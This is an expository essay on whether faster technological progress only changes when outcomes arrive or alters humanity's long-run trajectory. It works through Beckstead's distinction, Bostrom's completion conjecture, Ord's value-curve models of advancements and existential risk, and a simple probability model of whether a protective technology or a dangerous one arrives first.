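# Speed-ups and Trajectory Changes: When Faster Technological Progress Alters the Final Outcome

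## Arriving sooner and ending up somewhere else

Speeding up technological progress makes inventions, and the wealth and social change that follow from them, arrive earlier than they otherwise would. A trajectory change is a lasting difference in the path civilization follows or in where it ends up. A chemist who finds a better battery this year may have beaten a rival by eighteen months, and batteries a century from now will probably be the same as they would have been without that chemist. A nuclear war that killed everyone would be a trajectory change, because nobody would be left to undo it. People who fund research or argue about how fast to build artificial intelligence would like to know which sort of effect they are having, but it is often hard to tell.

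Nick Beckstead's doctoral dissertation in philosophy, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), divides the benefits of doing good into proximate benefits, benefits from speeding up development, and trajectory changes. Proximate benefits are fairly short-run and fairly predictable. If someone cures a child's blindness, the proximate benefit is that the child has a better life. But the child may also earn more as an adult, the parents get time back, the school spends less, and other people gain from all of that. Beckstead calls these knock-on consequences ripple effects. Often they amount to a speed-up, in which the world moves along its trajectory more quickly because the country's economy develops very slightly faster or some technical or cultural innovation arrives a little sooner. In other cases an action changes the trajectory itself.

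Beckstead uses "trajectory" to mean a rough summary of how the future unfolds, and he suggests picturing it as a collection of graphs. Each graph plots one large-scale variable over time, such as how rich people are, which technologies they have, how happy they are, how far science and culture have developed, or how well things are going overall. The summary would include whether electric light is available, but not who patented it. Beckstead adds in a note that if the world is not deterministic enough, there may be many possible trajectories, and it would be more precise to speak of a probability distribution over them. He uses "trajectory" anyway because the longer phrase is clumsy.

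If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so later, so his invention gave the world some extra years of electric light, plus whatever those years made happen sooner. Beckstead thinks something similar is probably true of computers, candles, wheelbarrows and the printing press. The US Constitution, by contrast, was argued out by a specific group of men who could easily have produced a different document. Its legal and historical setting now makes it hard to change, so the choice partly reinforces itself. If someone else had been about to write the same text, or if the text had not lasted, the Constitution would not count as a trajectory change.

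How long the change must last is a harder question. Beckstead wants effects that outlast the standard social-science examples of path dependence, such as the QWERTY keyboard, and his dissertation is about millions of years or more. He concedes that the far future seems unlikely to inherit many present institutions exactly as they are. The Constitution therefore illustrates the idea over centuries, and showing that it matters on the scale he cares about would take a further argument. He also has a more general doubt, because if people today can fix a future problem, the people living then can usually fix it too. But later generations may have different values and not consider it a problem, he notes, or a standard may have become so entrenched that fixing it isn't worth the effort.

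This doubt does not apply to an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk in *Existential Risk*. Extinction of the species is not quite necessary or sufficient. Bostrom (2009) notes in *The Future of Humanity* that *Homo sapiens* might disappear without disaster if new forms of intelligent life carried on what people had valued, and that a sufficiently horrible global tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would be an existential catastrophe even if humans survived. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds the notion less clear than its popularity suggests. One can define it by what the world actually loses or by what happens to its prospects, and prospects can mean expected value or potential. The plain definition is enough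 for distinguishing a change in when we arrive from a change in where we end up, since what matters there is that the loss is permanent. Beckstead counts preventing such a catastrophe as an extreme trajectory change and puts the loss of a well-loved species of dolphin near the other end of his scale.

### The technological completion conjecture

Edison's case seems to reflect a general pattern. If other people would eventually have come up with nearly every invention, then in the long run humanity will gain the same capabilities whatever anyone does now, and only the dates will vary. Bostrom made this idea more precise in his technological completion conjecture, which holds that humanity will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology", provided that "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease".

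Bostrom's reason is that neglect rarely lasts. Researchers may reach a neglected capability indirectly, or general advances in instruments and understanding may make the direct route so easy that even a tiny effort succeeds. In a note, he compares research effort to sand poured into a large but finite box, whose volume represents all the basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide. How one pours the sand determines where it piles up and how fast, but the box fills if the pouring continues.

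The conjecture is about important basic capabilities, not particular devices. Being able to light a room after dark at the flick of a switch is a capability, and a glowing filament in a glass bulb is one way to have it. The conjecture could be true in a world that never invented the filament bulb. *Technological completion conjecture*, an entry in the online encyclopedia of the Effective Altruism Forum, omits "important" and "basic" and paraphrases the conjecture as the claim that every technological capability the laws of physics allow will eventually be developed. That version is much easier to refute, because a single trivial capability that nobody ever develops would be a counterexample.

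Bostrom also uses "technology" very broadly, for techniques, processes and institutions as well as machines. In his sense, double-entry bookkeeping and *Robert's Rules of Order*, the American manual for running meetings, are technologies, and the US Constitution would be one too. The conjecture would then cover the ability to govern a large federation under written law, but leave open which text is used. This makes Beckstead's two examples more alike than they look, because in each a capability was plausibly on its way and its particular form was undecided. But people cannot replace a constitution whenever they like, as they can replace filament bulbs with LEDs.

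The condition that research does not cease matters as much as the restriction to basic capabilities. Extinction would end research. So might a very stable political order of the sort Bostrom describes, one that has greatly increased powers of surveillance and population control and chooses to preserve the status quo. The box analogy is slightly misleading here, because the person pouring stands outside the box and can keep pouring however the contents pile up. Real researchers are exposed to the effects of the technologies they develop, and progress in the wrong area can end their work.

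Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false even if research continued forever. Some capability may be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort, or humanity may be able to develop a technology and never do so. He allows that a reader might accept the general idea without believing the strict claim, and might then look for exceptions. That is probably sensible, because the case for the conjecture is a plausibility argument, and no finite stretch of history could establish a claim about "all" capabilities over unlimited time.

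Even if everything gets invented eventually, that fixes little beyond which technologies are on the final list. It leaves open when they arrive and in what order. Bostrom says outright that directing research funds one way rather than another can bring some capabilities sooner. He also says the eventual result may depend on the order of arrival, along with the social, legal and cultural frameworks around a technology, the choices of individuals and institutions, and chance. Having a capability does not mean that anybody uses it, or uses it in a given way. It also matters who holds it, since two worlds could have exactly the same technologies, with a free federation in charge of them in one and an irremovable tyranny in the other. So even if everything gets invented eventually, it does not follow that timing makes no lasting difference.

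### Two terms with several meanings

Part of the difficulty in this subject is vocabulary. If Beckstead's graphs are read literally, every speed-up changes the position or shape of the curves, so every speed-up is a trajectory change and the distinction between the two is lost. Time is on the horizontal axis, so every line moves left if everything happens a year earlier, and the rising lines get steeper if progress is faster.

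The philosopher Toby Ord more or less accepts the literal reading in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. He plots the value of humanity at each moment against time, calls the curve the trajectory, and studies four idealised changes to it. An advancement shifts the curve earlier by a fixed amount. What Ord calls a speed-up compresses the curve, so that progress runs faster by a constant factor from then on. A gain raises the curve by a fixed amount, and an enhancement raises it by a fixed proportion. All four alter the trajectory in his sense, including advancements and speed-ups, which change only the timing.

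Ord also uses "speed-up" more narrowly than others do, reserving it for a lasting change of pace by a constant factor. In his forum post about *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, he complains that people who talk about speed-ups often conflate two concepts and mainly have advancements in mind. A reader of the post proposed calling the constant-factor case "acceleration", partly because Beckstead had already used "speed-up" more loosely. Ord declined because the speed is what changes permanently. He has a point, but the wide sense is too useful to give up. Below, a speed-up is any intervention that makes developments arrive earlier, and a delay is the opposite. "Advancement" keeps Ord's meaning of a one-off shift by a fixed amount, and "rate increase" replaces his "speed-up".

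The meaning of "trajectory change" has drifted further. William MacAskill, another philosopher of the long term, replied to the same post that one can improve the future either by raising its average value over time or by making it last longer. In his book *What We Owe the Future*, he uses "trajectory change" only for raising the average and calls making the future last longer "ensuring civilisational survival". He therefore doesn't count preventing extinction as a trajectory change, although it was Beckstead's extreme example of one. He separates the two kinds of improvement because, if the future has zero or negative value, making it longer does no good, while making it better on average still does. He also told Ord that they would have to sync up their terminology.

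Other definitions follow MacAskill in leaving catastrophe out. *Thoughts on trajectory changes*, which cites the Forethought Foundation, a research organisation, defines them as very persistent improvements in value given that no existential catastrophe happens. *Past and future trajectory changes*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also sets catastrophe aside, and requires that a change be sticky, morally significant and not inevitable. It explicitly excludes bringing about something that would have happened a bit later anyway. This last condition is useful, and the forum's encyclopedia entry *Trajectory change* lacks it. The entry requires a persistent change to total value at every point in the long-term future. If things keep getting better, reaching every stage a year early raises the value at every later point, so a mere advancement would count as a trajectory change.

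In a later essay on the value of the long-term future, Beckstead kept his broad use of "trajectory change", which covers both small but important changes in humanity's long-term development and drastic losses. The broad use suits this report better, provided it excludes inevitable changes. A trajectory change is therefore a lasting difference in the path civilization follows or where it ends up, rather than in when it gets there, and an existential catastrophe is the clearest example.

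### Same states, different dates

One can describe civilization at any moment as a point in a space of many dimensions, such as technological capacity, coordination and wisdom, and history as a path through that space. In a footnote, Ord leaves open whether two histories that trace the same path at different speeds count as different trajectories. If they don't, we can test an intervention by comparing the history with it to the history without it, ignoring dates. If both pass through the same states in the same order, the intervention changed only the timing. If they reach different states and the difference lasts, it changed the trajectory.

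Let *x*(*t*) be the state of the world at time *t* in the default history and *x*\*(*t*) the state in the altered one. The change affects only timing if *x*\*(*t*) = *x*(*s*(*t*)) for some increasing function *s*. At time *t*, the altered history is then in the state that the default history reaches at time *s*(*t*). The change is an advancement if the lead, *s*(*t*) − *t*, is constant, and a rate increase if the lead grows in proportion to the time elapsed.

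The test has to compare coarse states, like those on Beckstead's graphs, because no two histories match in full detail. Beckstead discusses a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons*, in which a community's choice to conserve or deplete its resources very probably changes when and how couples conceive, and so who exists later. Inventing the light bulb earlier would presumably do the same. Someone also has to judge which variables to include, so a person who cares about dolphins may see a trajectory change where another person sees none.

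The word "lasting" also needs defining, because histories can diverge for a while and then converge. Ord suggests that an effect might count as lasting if it persists for at least a tenth of humanity's entire future, and admits that any precise cut-off is arbitrary. This one is also very demanding. If humanity has a million years ahead of it, an effect would have to persist for 100,000 years, so no event in recorded history could have met the standard yet.

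The comparison must also be with what would have happened otherwise, and this is where people most often go wrong. Agriculture seems to have permanently quickened the pace of history. But it arose independently in at least five parts of the world, and Ord concludes that any one of those beginnings probably only brought forward a change that was coming regardless. Compared with what would have happened anyway, a rate increase that was bound to happen is only an advancement. The same difficulty affects trajectory changes. *Past and future trajectory changes* takes the Indian caste system as its leading historical candidate. Genetic evidence shows that marriage within caste groups goes back thousands of years, so there is little doubt about persistence, but the essay describes avoidability as the hardest of its three criteria to establish.

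A speed-up passes the test cleanly only if all developments move together, the weapon along with the treaty and the pathogen along with the vaccine. Ord expects that real attempts to advance progress would shift some areas more than others. Suppose a dangerous technology was due in 2050 and the safeguard against it in 2045, and new funding brings the danger forward ten years, to 2040, and the safeguard two years, to 2043. Humanity still gets both, as the completion conjecture requires, and gets them sooner. But for three years the world has the danger without the safeguard, which would never have happened by default. It may come through those years unharmed and rejoin the old path slightly ahead of schedule, or something irreversible may happen that changes the final outcome.

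## What it is worth to reach the same future earlier

Suppose a speed-up did make everything happen earlier together. Ord works out what such a change would be worth in an essay that is now a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Hilary Greaves, Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad. His answer depends mostly on whether humanity's end would also come sooner, which discussions of progress rarely mention.

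### Value as the area under a curve

Ord writes *v*(*t*) for the value of humanity per year at time *t*, counting from today, and τ for the number of years humanity has left. The total value of the future, *V*, is the area under the curve of *v*(*t*) from 0 to τ, which equals the average value per year, *v̄*, multiplied by τ. What counts towards *v* depends on one's ethics. A classical utilitarian would count all the happiness at time *t* minus all the suffering, and somebody else might add knowledge, art or the state of the environment.

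Nobody knows the shape of this curve, so Ord studies changes simple enough that their value depends mostly on just four quantities: the value now, *v*(0); the value at the end, *v*(τ); the average value; and the duration. We don't know these quantities either.

Suppose humanity produces 1 unit of value a year today and 100 units a year at the end, with an average of 80 over a future of a million years, roughly how long a typical species lasts. The whole future is then worth 80 million units. To fit these numbers, annual value could rise at a constant rate for about 404,000 years and then stay at 100.

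### Cutting the future into three pieces

An advancement shifts the future curve to the left by some short time δ*t*, say a year. Suppose A is the coming year of the default history, B is everything from the end of that year until humanity ends at τ, and C is the extra year that would have followed if humanity had not ended then. By default, people live through A and B. With a one-year advancement, they skip A and start on B now.

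Whether they also get C depends on what finishes them off. An exogenous end comes on a date that progress doesn't affect. In that case people reach the end of B with a year to spare and live through C as well, so they have exchanged A for C. A short slice of the curve is nearly a rectangle, which means that A is worth about *v*(0) × δ*t* and C about *v*(τ) × δ*t*. The advancement is therefore worth about

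(*v*(τ) − *v*(0)) × δ*t*.

An endogenous end is one that progress itself brings forward. In the simplest version it arrives exactly a year early, along with everything else. People then live through B alone. They have lost A and got nothing in return, and the advancement is worth about

−*v*(0) × δ*t*.

In the example, a one-year advancement is worth about +99 units if the end is exogenous and −1 if it is endogenous. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord compares the endogenous case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the great songs sooner but hears one song fewer. He lists the sun burning out, a supervolcanic eruption and an asteroid impact as exogenous ends, and nuclear war, using up resources too early, and a slow build-up of bureaucracy or decadence as endogenous ones.

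The negative sign depends on the assumption that the present is worth having. Someone who thinks the suffering of animals on factory farms outweighs everything good in human lives would consider *v*(0) negative and would want to skip a year of the present. This could be an argument for progress, but advocates of progress don't usually make it.

The rectangles are approximations, and Ord also lets the curve jump to its new position, though it would have to climb there. Neither simplification introduces much error. If the value of humanity changes by less than 5% a year, the estimates of A and C are right to within 5% for advancements of up to a year. Real advancements would probably be closer to days. Ord thinks that putting the whole world a year ahead might take work comparable to a year's work from everyone alive.

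### Why a longer future adds nothing

A lead lasting a million years is worth only 99 units, or about one year at the final level, because people in each year get what they would otherwise have had in the following year. The improvement in year *t* is therefore *v*(*t* + 1) − *v*(*t*). When we add up these differences over the whole future, every value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the total is the last value minus the first.

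On the curve that climbs and then levels off, the advancement makes each year of the climb better by about 0.000245 units, which adds up to 99 over 404,000 years. After that it makes no difference, because the level is 100 either way. The total gain would still be 99 if the plateau lasted a billion years. If the end is endogenous, the advancement also removes a final year worth 100, leaving a net loss of 1.

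So an advancement can be permanent without its value growing with the length of the future. A longer future may still help indirectly, if it gives humanity time to reach a higher level of value. If humanity goes through a long decline and its last years are worse than the present, an advancement does harm even when the end date is fixed. Ord notes that a temporary lead would be better in that case. If the lead disappears at some earlier moment, its worth is the difference between the value at that moment and the value now, times δ*t*, and no longer depends on what causes humanity's end. The lead is worth most if it lasts until humanity's best moment and then disappears.

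### Changing the pace and changing the height

If progress is 1% faster, civilization does in 100 years what would have taken 101, which saves about 9,900 years over a million-year history. With an exogenous end, people go through the entire default history in about 990,100 years and spend the remaining 9,900 at roughly the final level. They gain 20 units for each of those 9,900 years, because they live them at the final level instead of the average one. With an endogenous end, people spend slightly less time at every stage and history ends sooner, so they lose 9,900 years at the average value of 80.

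Ord's gains raise the curve by a fixed amount and his enhancements raise it by a fixed proportion, without changing the timing. Saving a species from extinction might be a gain, if the species has value in itself and that value is proportional to how long it lasts. Better guiding values might be an enhancement, if they lasted. The table compares all of these with a small increase in the chance of surviving the present period. In the table, γ is the factor a change multiplies by, such as 1.01 for a 1% increase, and δ*v* is the size of a gain.

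| Change | Approximate worth | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| One-year advancement, exogenous end | (*v*(τ) − *v*(0)) δ*t* | +99 |
| One-year advancement, endogenous end | −*v*(0) δ*t* | −1 |
| 1% rate increase, exogenous end | (*v*(τ) − *v̄*)(1 − 1/γ) τ | +198,000 |
| 1% rate increase, endogenous end | −*v̄* (1 − 1/γ) τ | −792,000 |
| Gain of 0.01 units a year | δ*v* τ | +10,000 |
| 1% enhancement | (γ − 1) *v̄* τ | +800,000 |
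| Survival chance higher by one part in a million | (γ − 1) *v̄* τ | +80 |

The figures for rate increases are much larger than those for advancements because every formula except the two for advancements contains τ. But those larger figures require the faster pace to last for the full million years. If it lasted 1,000 years, the world would make 1,010 years of progress in that time and then keep a ten-year lead, which is an advancement worth roughly 990 units with an exogenous end.

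In an exchange with Ord, MacAskill said he could not see what action would speed up the whole of the future, unless the future is short. He expects that value will eventually either level off or reach a hard limit on how fast it can grow, perhaps set by how quickly people can settle the stars. Ord replied that a change of pace still counts as one even if it matters only before the plateau, but he agreed that rate increases are more useful as a theoretical tool than as something to aim for now. Historical evidence is also needed to settle whether the faster pace would have come anyway.

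### Speed against survival

To compare speed with safety, Ord treats the existential risk of our own time as a single possible event now that would leave the future worth nothing. Raising humanity's chance of survival from 80% to 81% multiplies the expected value of the future by 81/80, or 1.0125. The initial risk does not affect the comparison, because it reduces the expected value of an advancement and of the future in the same proportion.

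In the example of a million-year future, a one-year advancement with an exogenous end is worth 99, about the same as a one-in-a-million improvement in survival, which is worth 80. Ord thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve. He guesses that a small group of people has already achieved it, but he offers no measurement, and it is hard to imagine how anyone could measure it. A stronger argument for improving survival is that its value grows with the length of the future. If the future lasts a billion years and the heights stay the same, the improvement in survival is worth 80,000, while the advancement is still worth 99.

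Bostrom (2003) made the comparison twenty years earlier, on a larger scale. *Astronomical Waste* begins with a seemingly overwhelming argument for haste. Stars are burning and nobody is using their energy. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains perhaps 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each, it could hold 10²³ people at a time, and every second of delay in settling it would mean losing more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives a second. A utilitarian who adds up lives seems bound to conclude that nothing matters as much as faster technology.

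Bostrom nonetheless concludes that, for someone who wants as many good lives as possible, safety matters far more than speed, because a civilization that destroys itself never settles space. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays anyone could realistically cause or prevent last for years or decades. He calculates that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. The interests of people alive today may instead favor speed, since they would not live to benefit after a long delay.

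His figure of "over ten million" years is cautious. If a settled universe produces value at a steady rate, a delay that uses up 1% of the future loses 1% of its value. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, and galaxies last for billions of years. The figure is even more cautious if the chance of survival is well below 100%, because adding one percentage point is then a relative increase of more than 1%.

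However, a delay may lose us more than the years themselves, because the universe is expanding and the most distant galaxies are moving out of reach. Ord estimates that setting out a year later would reduce the number of stars we could reach by about one in five billion. At that rate, it would take some 50 million years to lose 1% of them, so Bostrom's conclusion still holds.

MacAskill raised a harder case in the same exchange. If other civilizations are also expanding, and humanity would meet them in about a billion years, he calculates that each year of delay loses roughly a millionth of the accessible resources. One percentage point of survival would then make up for only ten thousand years of delay. Using a rough model, Ord estimates an annual loss nearer one part in 300 million if such civilizations arise a billion light years apart, and he thinks it more likely that we are alone in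 the region we could affect. MacAskill also points out that some delays could be much longer than a year, since a collapse to pre-industrial technology might set humanity back thousands of years. Even so, he regards the loss from delay as much smaller than the loss from existential risks of our own making.

Beckstead reached a similar verdict in his dissertation, where he compared speed-ups of decades with 10,000 expected years of civilization. His own cautious assumptions are enough to produce a number of that size. He argues that it would be overconfident to put the chance of humanity surviving for the Earth's remaining billion habitable years below 1%. A 1% chance alone gives an expected future of ten million years, and reducing the risk of early extinction by one in a thousand would then add 10,000 expected years. Bringing all of technology forward by thirty years would be an astonishing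 achievement, but thirty years is far less than 10,000. The comparison depends on a long future being possible. If civilization had only a few centuries left whatever anyone did, thirty years would be a large part of that time.

### If progress levels off

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI safety, has a simpler argument against valuing speed for its long-run effects. He grants that progress has made people's lives much better and that speeding it up would be very good for the next few generations. But progress has to slow down eventually. He cites a calculation by the economist Robin Hanson that if growth continued at 1% of its present rate for 1% of the sun's remaining lifetime, each atom in the galaxy would have to be about 10¹⁴⁰ times as valuable as the whole of modern society. Christiano argues that long before then, our descendants will live in a world where progress has mostly ended,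 and that further progress today doesn't make that world any better. If the world of 1800 had suddenly been replaced with the world of 1900, the people of the nineteenth century would have been much better off, and everything after that would have happened a hundred years earlier.

Ord replied that this differs somewhat from his own argument. A plateau may be very high. If civilization has spread to billions of billions of worlds by the time it levels off, one more year there is worth a great deal, and an advancement adds that year if the end date is exogenous. The plateau stops the benefit from growing with the length of the future, which makes other things, such as survival, comparatively more important. But it does not make progress as likely to be harmful as helpful. That conclusion requires the curve to end and the timing of that end to depend on progress.

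Christiano and Ord mostly judge the advancement by different standards. In the example, it is worth 99 years of life at the present level, which is a lot by any ordinary standard, so Ord is right that it is still a benefit. But it is also only about one part in 800,000 of the whole future, so Christiano is right that it hardly changes the long run.

If value instead grew exponentially until the very end, with no plateau, being a year ahead would make every future moment better by the same percentage. The advancement would then work like an enhancement and could compete with reducing existential risk. But MacAskill calculates in *What We Owe the Future*, much as Hanson does, that after 10,000 years of 2% growth the economy would have to produce 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. In his summary of the published chapter for the forum thread *Summary thread essays on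 longtermism chapters*, Ord still says that exponential growth in value is unlikely over the very long run.

More modestly, value might grow with the cube of time, for instance if people spread through space in all directions and every new place added its own stream of value. The final level would then be about four times the average, so a one-year advancement with an exogenous end would add roughly 4/τ of the total, or four parts in a million over a million years. That is more than in the example, but still tiny.

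MacAskill objects that exponential growth might never stop. This is very unlikely, but it would make the future so much more valuable that most of the expected value might lie in that possibility, and advancements would then matter a great deal. He says he hates this argument. Ord does not want to follow it either, but admits he has no principled reason for refusing. Anyone who compares speed and safety by expected value has to decide which remote possibilities to ignore.

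### Impatience, addition and an end

The framework gives a year in the distant future the same weight as a year now. Economists usually discount later benefits, partly for reasons that make sense for money. A dollar received later is worth less because an earlier dollar could have been invested, and because people will probably be richer by then. These reasons don't apply here because Ord is adding up value itself. The risk that nobody will be left to enjoy a benefit does matter, but he would include it in the probabilities. The remaining reason to discount is pure impatience, which Ord rejects because he thinks people deserve equal treatment whenever they live. He also cites experimental evidence that people are roughly indifferent to timing when the benefits go to others.

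Pure impatience changes the result completely. Even at a discount rate of 0.01% a year, a loss a million years away counts for less than one part in 10⁴³. The final year that an endogenous end takes away is worth practically nothing, so an advancement looks good whatever happens at the end. Ord thinks this is a poor way to defend progress. If uniform progress is bad for people as a whole and good only once we stop caring about the last of them, then arguing for it means arguing for taking from future people to benefit present ones.

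The framework also assumes that value belongs to particular times and can be added up across them. Many theories of population ethics, which deals with how to value futures containing different numbers of people, allow this, including the view that only total wellbeing matters. The view that only the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives matters doesn't allow it, and can reverse the result. If the population is steady and the present is worse than average, removing a year of the present raises the average, so an endogenous end would no longer make an advancement bad.

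Value does not have to arrive as a steady flow, either. A civilization might gather energy and materials for a very long time and wait to use them until the universe has cooled, when it can use them more efficiently. MacAskill notes that with a fixed stock like this, a permanent rate increase with an endogenous end would not reduce the total, because people would have the same resources to use. Ord had called this a tweak to the framework but conceded that it may be more. He worries that counting resources is also too simple, since it ignores what happens after the expansion ends.

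Another assumption is that the future is finite. In a model where progress goes on forever, the people of each year can receive the next year's benefits without anyone losing out. Ord says this reminds him uncomfortably of a Ponzi scheme, in which later investors' money pays the earlier ones and the debt never comes due because the scheme never ends. He suspects that this is why so few people noticed the problem. A finite future has a last year, however distant, so any assessment of a speed-up has to consider whether that year moves too.

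Some critics doubt that a one-year lead would last. They ask why its benefits would persist for a million years when the measurable benefits of most good works, such as health programmes in poor countries, seem to fade within decades or centuries. Ord replies that he is imagining the whole world a year ahead, including everything that drives further progress. Not much outside that progress fixes how well people will live in the year 3000. I would add that a health programme moves one variable and leaves the rest where they were.

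The problem remains when progress is uncertain. Suppose progress moves up and down at random, and the risk of extinction at any moment depends only on civilization's current level. If people jump to a higher level, they lose the value they would have produced on the way there, and then face the same prospects as if they had reached that level slowly. The jump is a loss on average if humanity was almost certain to get there anyway, but it could be well worth making if humanity was likely to die out or stagnate first.

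### Undermined, but not refuted

Ord concludes that the standard argument for progress is undermined. That argument holds that science, technology and better values have made people's lives longer, freer and more prosperous, so bringing all of it forward would leave the whole future better off. But whether advancing progress is good or bad depends on whether it also brings forward our end, and historians can't establish that from evidence that progress has improved lives so far.

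He says he is "not arguing that advancing progress is a bad thing", and he declines to judge which kind of ending is more likely. He describes himself as a natural optimist who found a gap in an argument he likes and hopes somebody will close it. His point concerns only whether to advance progress from its default path, so it does not directly undermine the claim that progress is better than stasis, or that people should protect progress if it is fragile.

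In a footnote, Ord mentions one promising way to close the gap. If the final years of humanity are ten times as good as the present ones, a 10% chance that the end is exogenous is enough for an advancement to break even. In general, an advancement has a positive expected gain if the chance of an exogenous end, multiplied by *v*(τ), exceeds *v*(0). In the example where the possible gain is 99 units and the possible loss is 1, the chance need only be above 1%. Someone who thought the two kinds of ending equally likely would expect to gain 49 units.

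This defence of progress is stronger than its place in a footnote suggests. Anyone who expects the far future to be much better than the present, and who judges by expected value, should probably still favour a uniform advancement. But historians of progress were making a different argument. This one relies on guesses about how humanity will end and how good its last years will be, and a civilization that outlasts its sun might spend those years in decline. It also assumes that the advancement does not change the chance of each ending.

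Progress might improve those chances. Earlier technology could, for example, protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes sooner. Ord doubts that this helps much, because the fossil record suggests that the natural risk of extinction is below one in a thousand per century, and the risks that progress has created appear to be larger. Faster progress might also let humanity avoid some danger along the way, but assessing that possibility requires a model of risk over time.

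If nobody can settle how humanity's end depends on progress, Ord proposes instead advancing some kinds of progress relative to others. He warns that this may be less welcome to advocates of progress than it sounds. If advancing everything would be bad but advancing certain parts would be good, then advancing the remaining parts would be even worse than advancing everything. He suggests that moral and institutional progress may be among the parts to advance, and there may even be a case for delaying technological, economic and scientific progress.

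## How faster progress can change which technology comes first

Ord's closing proposal, to advance some kinds of progress relative to others, concerns the order in which technologies arrive. Suppose that by default a dangerous technology will arrive in 20 years, and a technology that protects people against it in 30. If all progress moves five years ahead, they arrive in 15 and 25 years, still ten years apart. If progress instead runs twice as fast from today, they arrive in 10 and 15 years, which halves the gap. The dangerous technology still comes first in both cases.

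A uniform speed-up cannot make the protection arrive before the danger. By definition, it takes the world through the same states in the same order, including the period when the danger exists without the protection. It can, however, make that period shorter or longer. A burst of progress that begins after the danger has arrived shortens the period without changing when the danger arrives. If the burst instead ends before the danger arrives and a slump follows, the danger arrives sooner and the period lasts longer.

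The order reverses only if the later technology gains more time on the earlier one than the gap between them. In the example, the protection has to gain more than ten years on the danger. Bringing the protection forward by eight years still leaves it two years behind. Delaying the danger by three years as well would reverse the order, with the protection arriving in 22 years and the danger in 23.

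### When nobody knows the dates

If the arrival dates were known, a push would either reverse the order or leave it unchanged. In practice nobody knows the dates, so a push changes the odds of which technology comes first. A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate this, though it is not a forecast. Suppose the dangerous technology arrives at a rate of 4% a year and the protective one at 2%, so the average waits are 25 and 50 years. In any short period, the chance that a technology arrives, if it hasn't already, is its rate times the length of the period.

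The protective technology comes first at time *t* if it arrives then and the dangerous one has not arrived yet. The probability density for this is 0.02e^(−0.02*t*) × e^(−0.04*t*), and adding it up over all future times gives

0.02 / (0.04 + 0.02) = 1/3.

The two technologies have a combined arrival rate of 6% a year. The protective technology accounts for two of those six percentage points, so its chance of arriving first is 2/6, or 1/3. Doubling both rates makes the fraction 4/12, which is still 1/3.

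| Change | Dangerous rate | Protective rate | Chance that protection comes first | Average wait for the first arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 2% | 1/3 | 16.7 years |
| Both rates doubled | 8% | 4% | 1/3 | 8.3 years |
| Only the protective rate doubled | 4% | 4% | 1/2 | 12.5 years |
| Only the dangerous rate halved | 2% | 2% | 1/2 | 25 years |
| Only the dangerous rate doubled | 8% | 2% | 1/5 | 10 years |

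The chance that protection comes first depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so halving the dangerous rate raises that chance as much as doubling the protective one, though the two changes lead to very different arrival dates. Even a small change has an effect, since raising the protective rate by a tenth, from 2% to 2.2%, raises the chance from 33.3% to about 35.5%.

The model assumes that rates are constant, arrivals are independent, and each technology arrives all at once. It also builds in the completion conjecture, because anything with a constant positive rate eventually arrives. Constant rates are the least realistic assumption, since they imply that thirty years of work on a vaccine bring it no closer. But the result for uniform speed-ups doesn't depend on constant rates. If a speed-up compresses everything, including the build-up of knowledge, every possible history keeps its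 order, so the probabilities stay the same.

### Clocks outside research

Faster research may not speed up everything; for example, the protection may be a licensing law, an inspectorate or a treaty that arrives no sooner. If the institution's rate stays at 2% while the pace of research doubles, only the dangerous technology's rate rises, and the chance that protection comes first falls from 1/3 to 1/5. A programme to speed up all of science then has the same effect on the order as a programme to speed up only the dangerous technology.

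Faster research doesn't necessarily speed up treaties. Anders Sandberg recounts in *Differential Technology Development* that the United Nations issued a protocol banning blinding laser weapons in October 1995, and that it came into force in July 1998. Doubling the pace of laser research would probably not have made governments ratify it any sooner. Norms can take even longer, needing decades if they spread mainly because people who grew up with them replace people who didn't. Faster technological progress doesn't speed up that replacement, and longer lives would slow it down.

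A single step that doesn't speed up with technological progress is enough to change the odds. Suppose both technologies have the rates in the model, but a legal process prevents the protection from arriving for the first ten years. There is a 67% chance that the danger doesn't arrive in that time, and if it doesn't, the protection comes first a third of the time. The protection's overall chance of coming first is therefore about 22%. Doubling both rates without shortening the legal process reduces this to 15%. If the legal process also took half as long, the chance would return to 22%.

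Rapid development might also slow the protection itself. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a theoretical paper on how quickly to scale up a risky technology, notes that slower scaling gives more time to develop laws and technical remedies such as vaccines. Its model can include a rate at which the technology turns from harmful to safe, and that rate may fall as the technology spreads, because large-scale harms are harder to mitigate. A similar effect in the two-arrival model would lower the protective rate as the dangerous rate rose. If the dangerous rate doubled and the protective rate fell to 1%, protection would come first only one time in nine.

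This is an argument for slowing research in general when the protection doesn't depend on research. Halving the pace of all research would raise the chance in the example to 1/2. But the argument works only if the institution is already being developed. Lawmakers often respond to a technology only after they have seen it, in which case delaying the technology also delays the law.

Institutions can sometimes change faster than technology. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people can update some safeguards quickly, while some technical changes have to wait for hardware or experiments. An uneven advance may also partly correct itself. Ord expects that if only some domains advanced, the lagging ones would hold back further progress in the others. For example, a company that invents a drug early still has to wait for the regulator. Weapon makers may not have to wait for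 anyone, so this correction is probably weakest for technologies like weapons, where it would help most.

The timing of natural hazards also doesn't depend on technological progress, so faster progress helps by making protection available sooner. The effect on resource depletion is less clear. If a region empties an aquifer at a fixed rate, faster research gives it a better chance of finding a substitute before the water runs out. But if the same research makes the economy grow and people pump more, the aquifer runs out sooner too, and the region may gain nothing.

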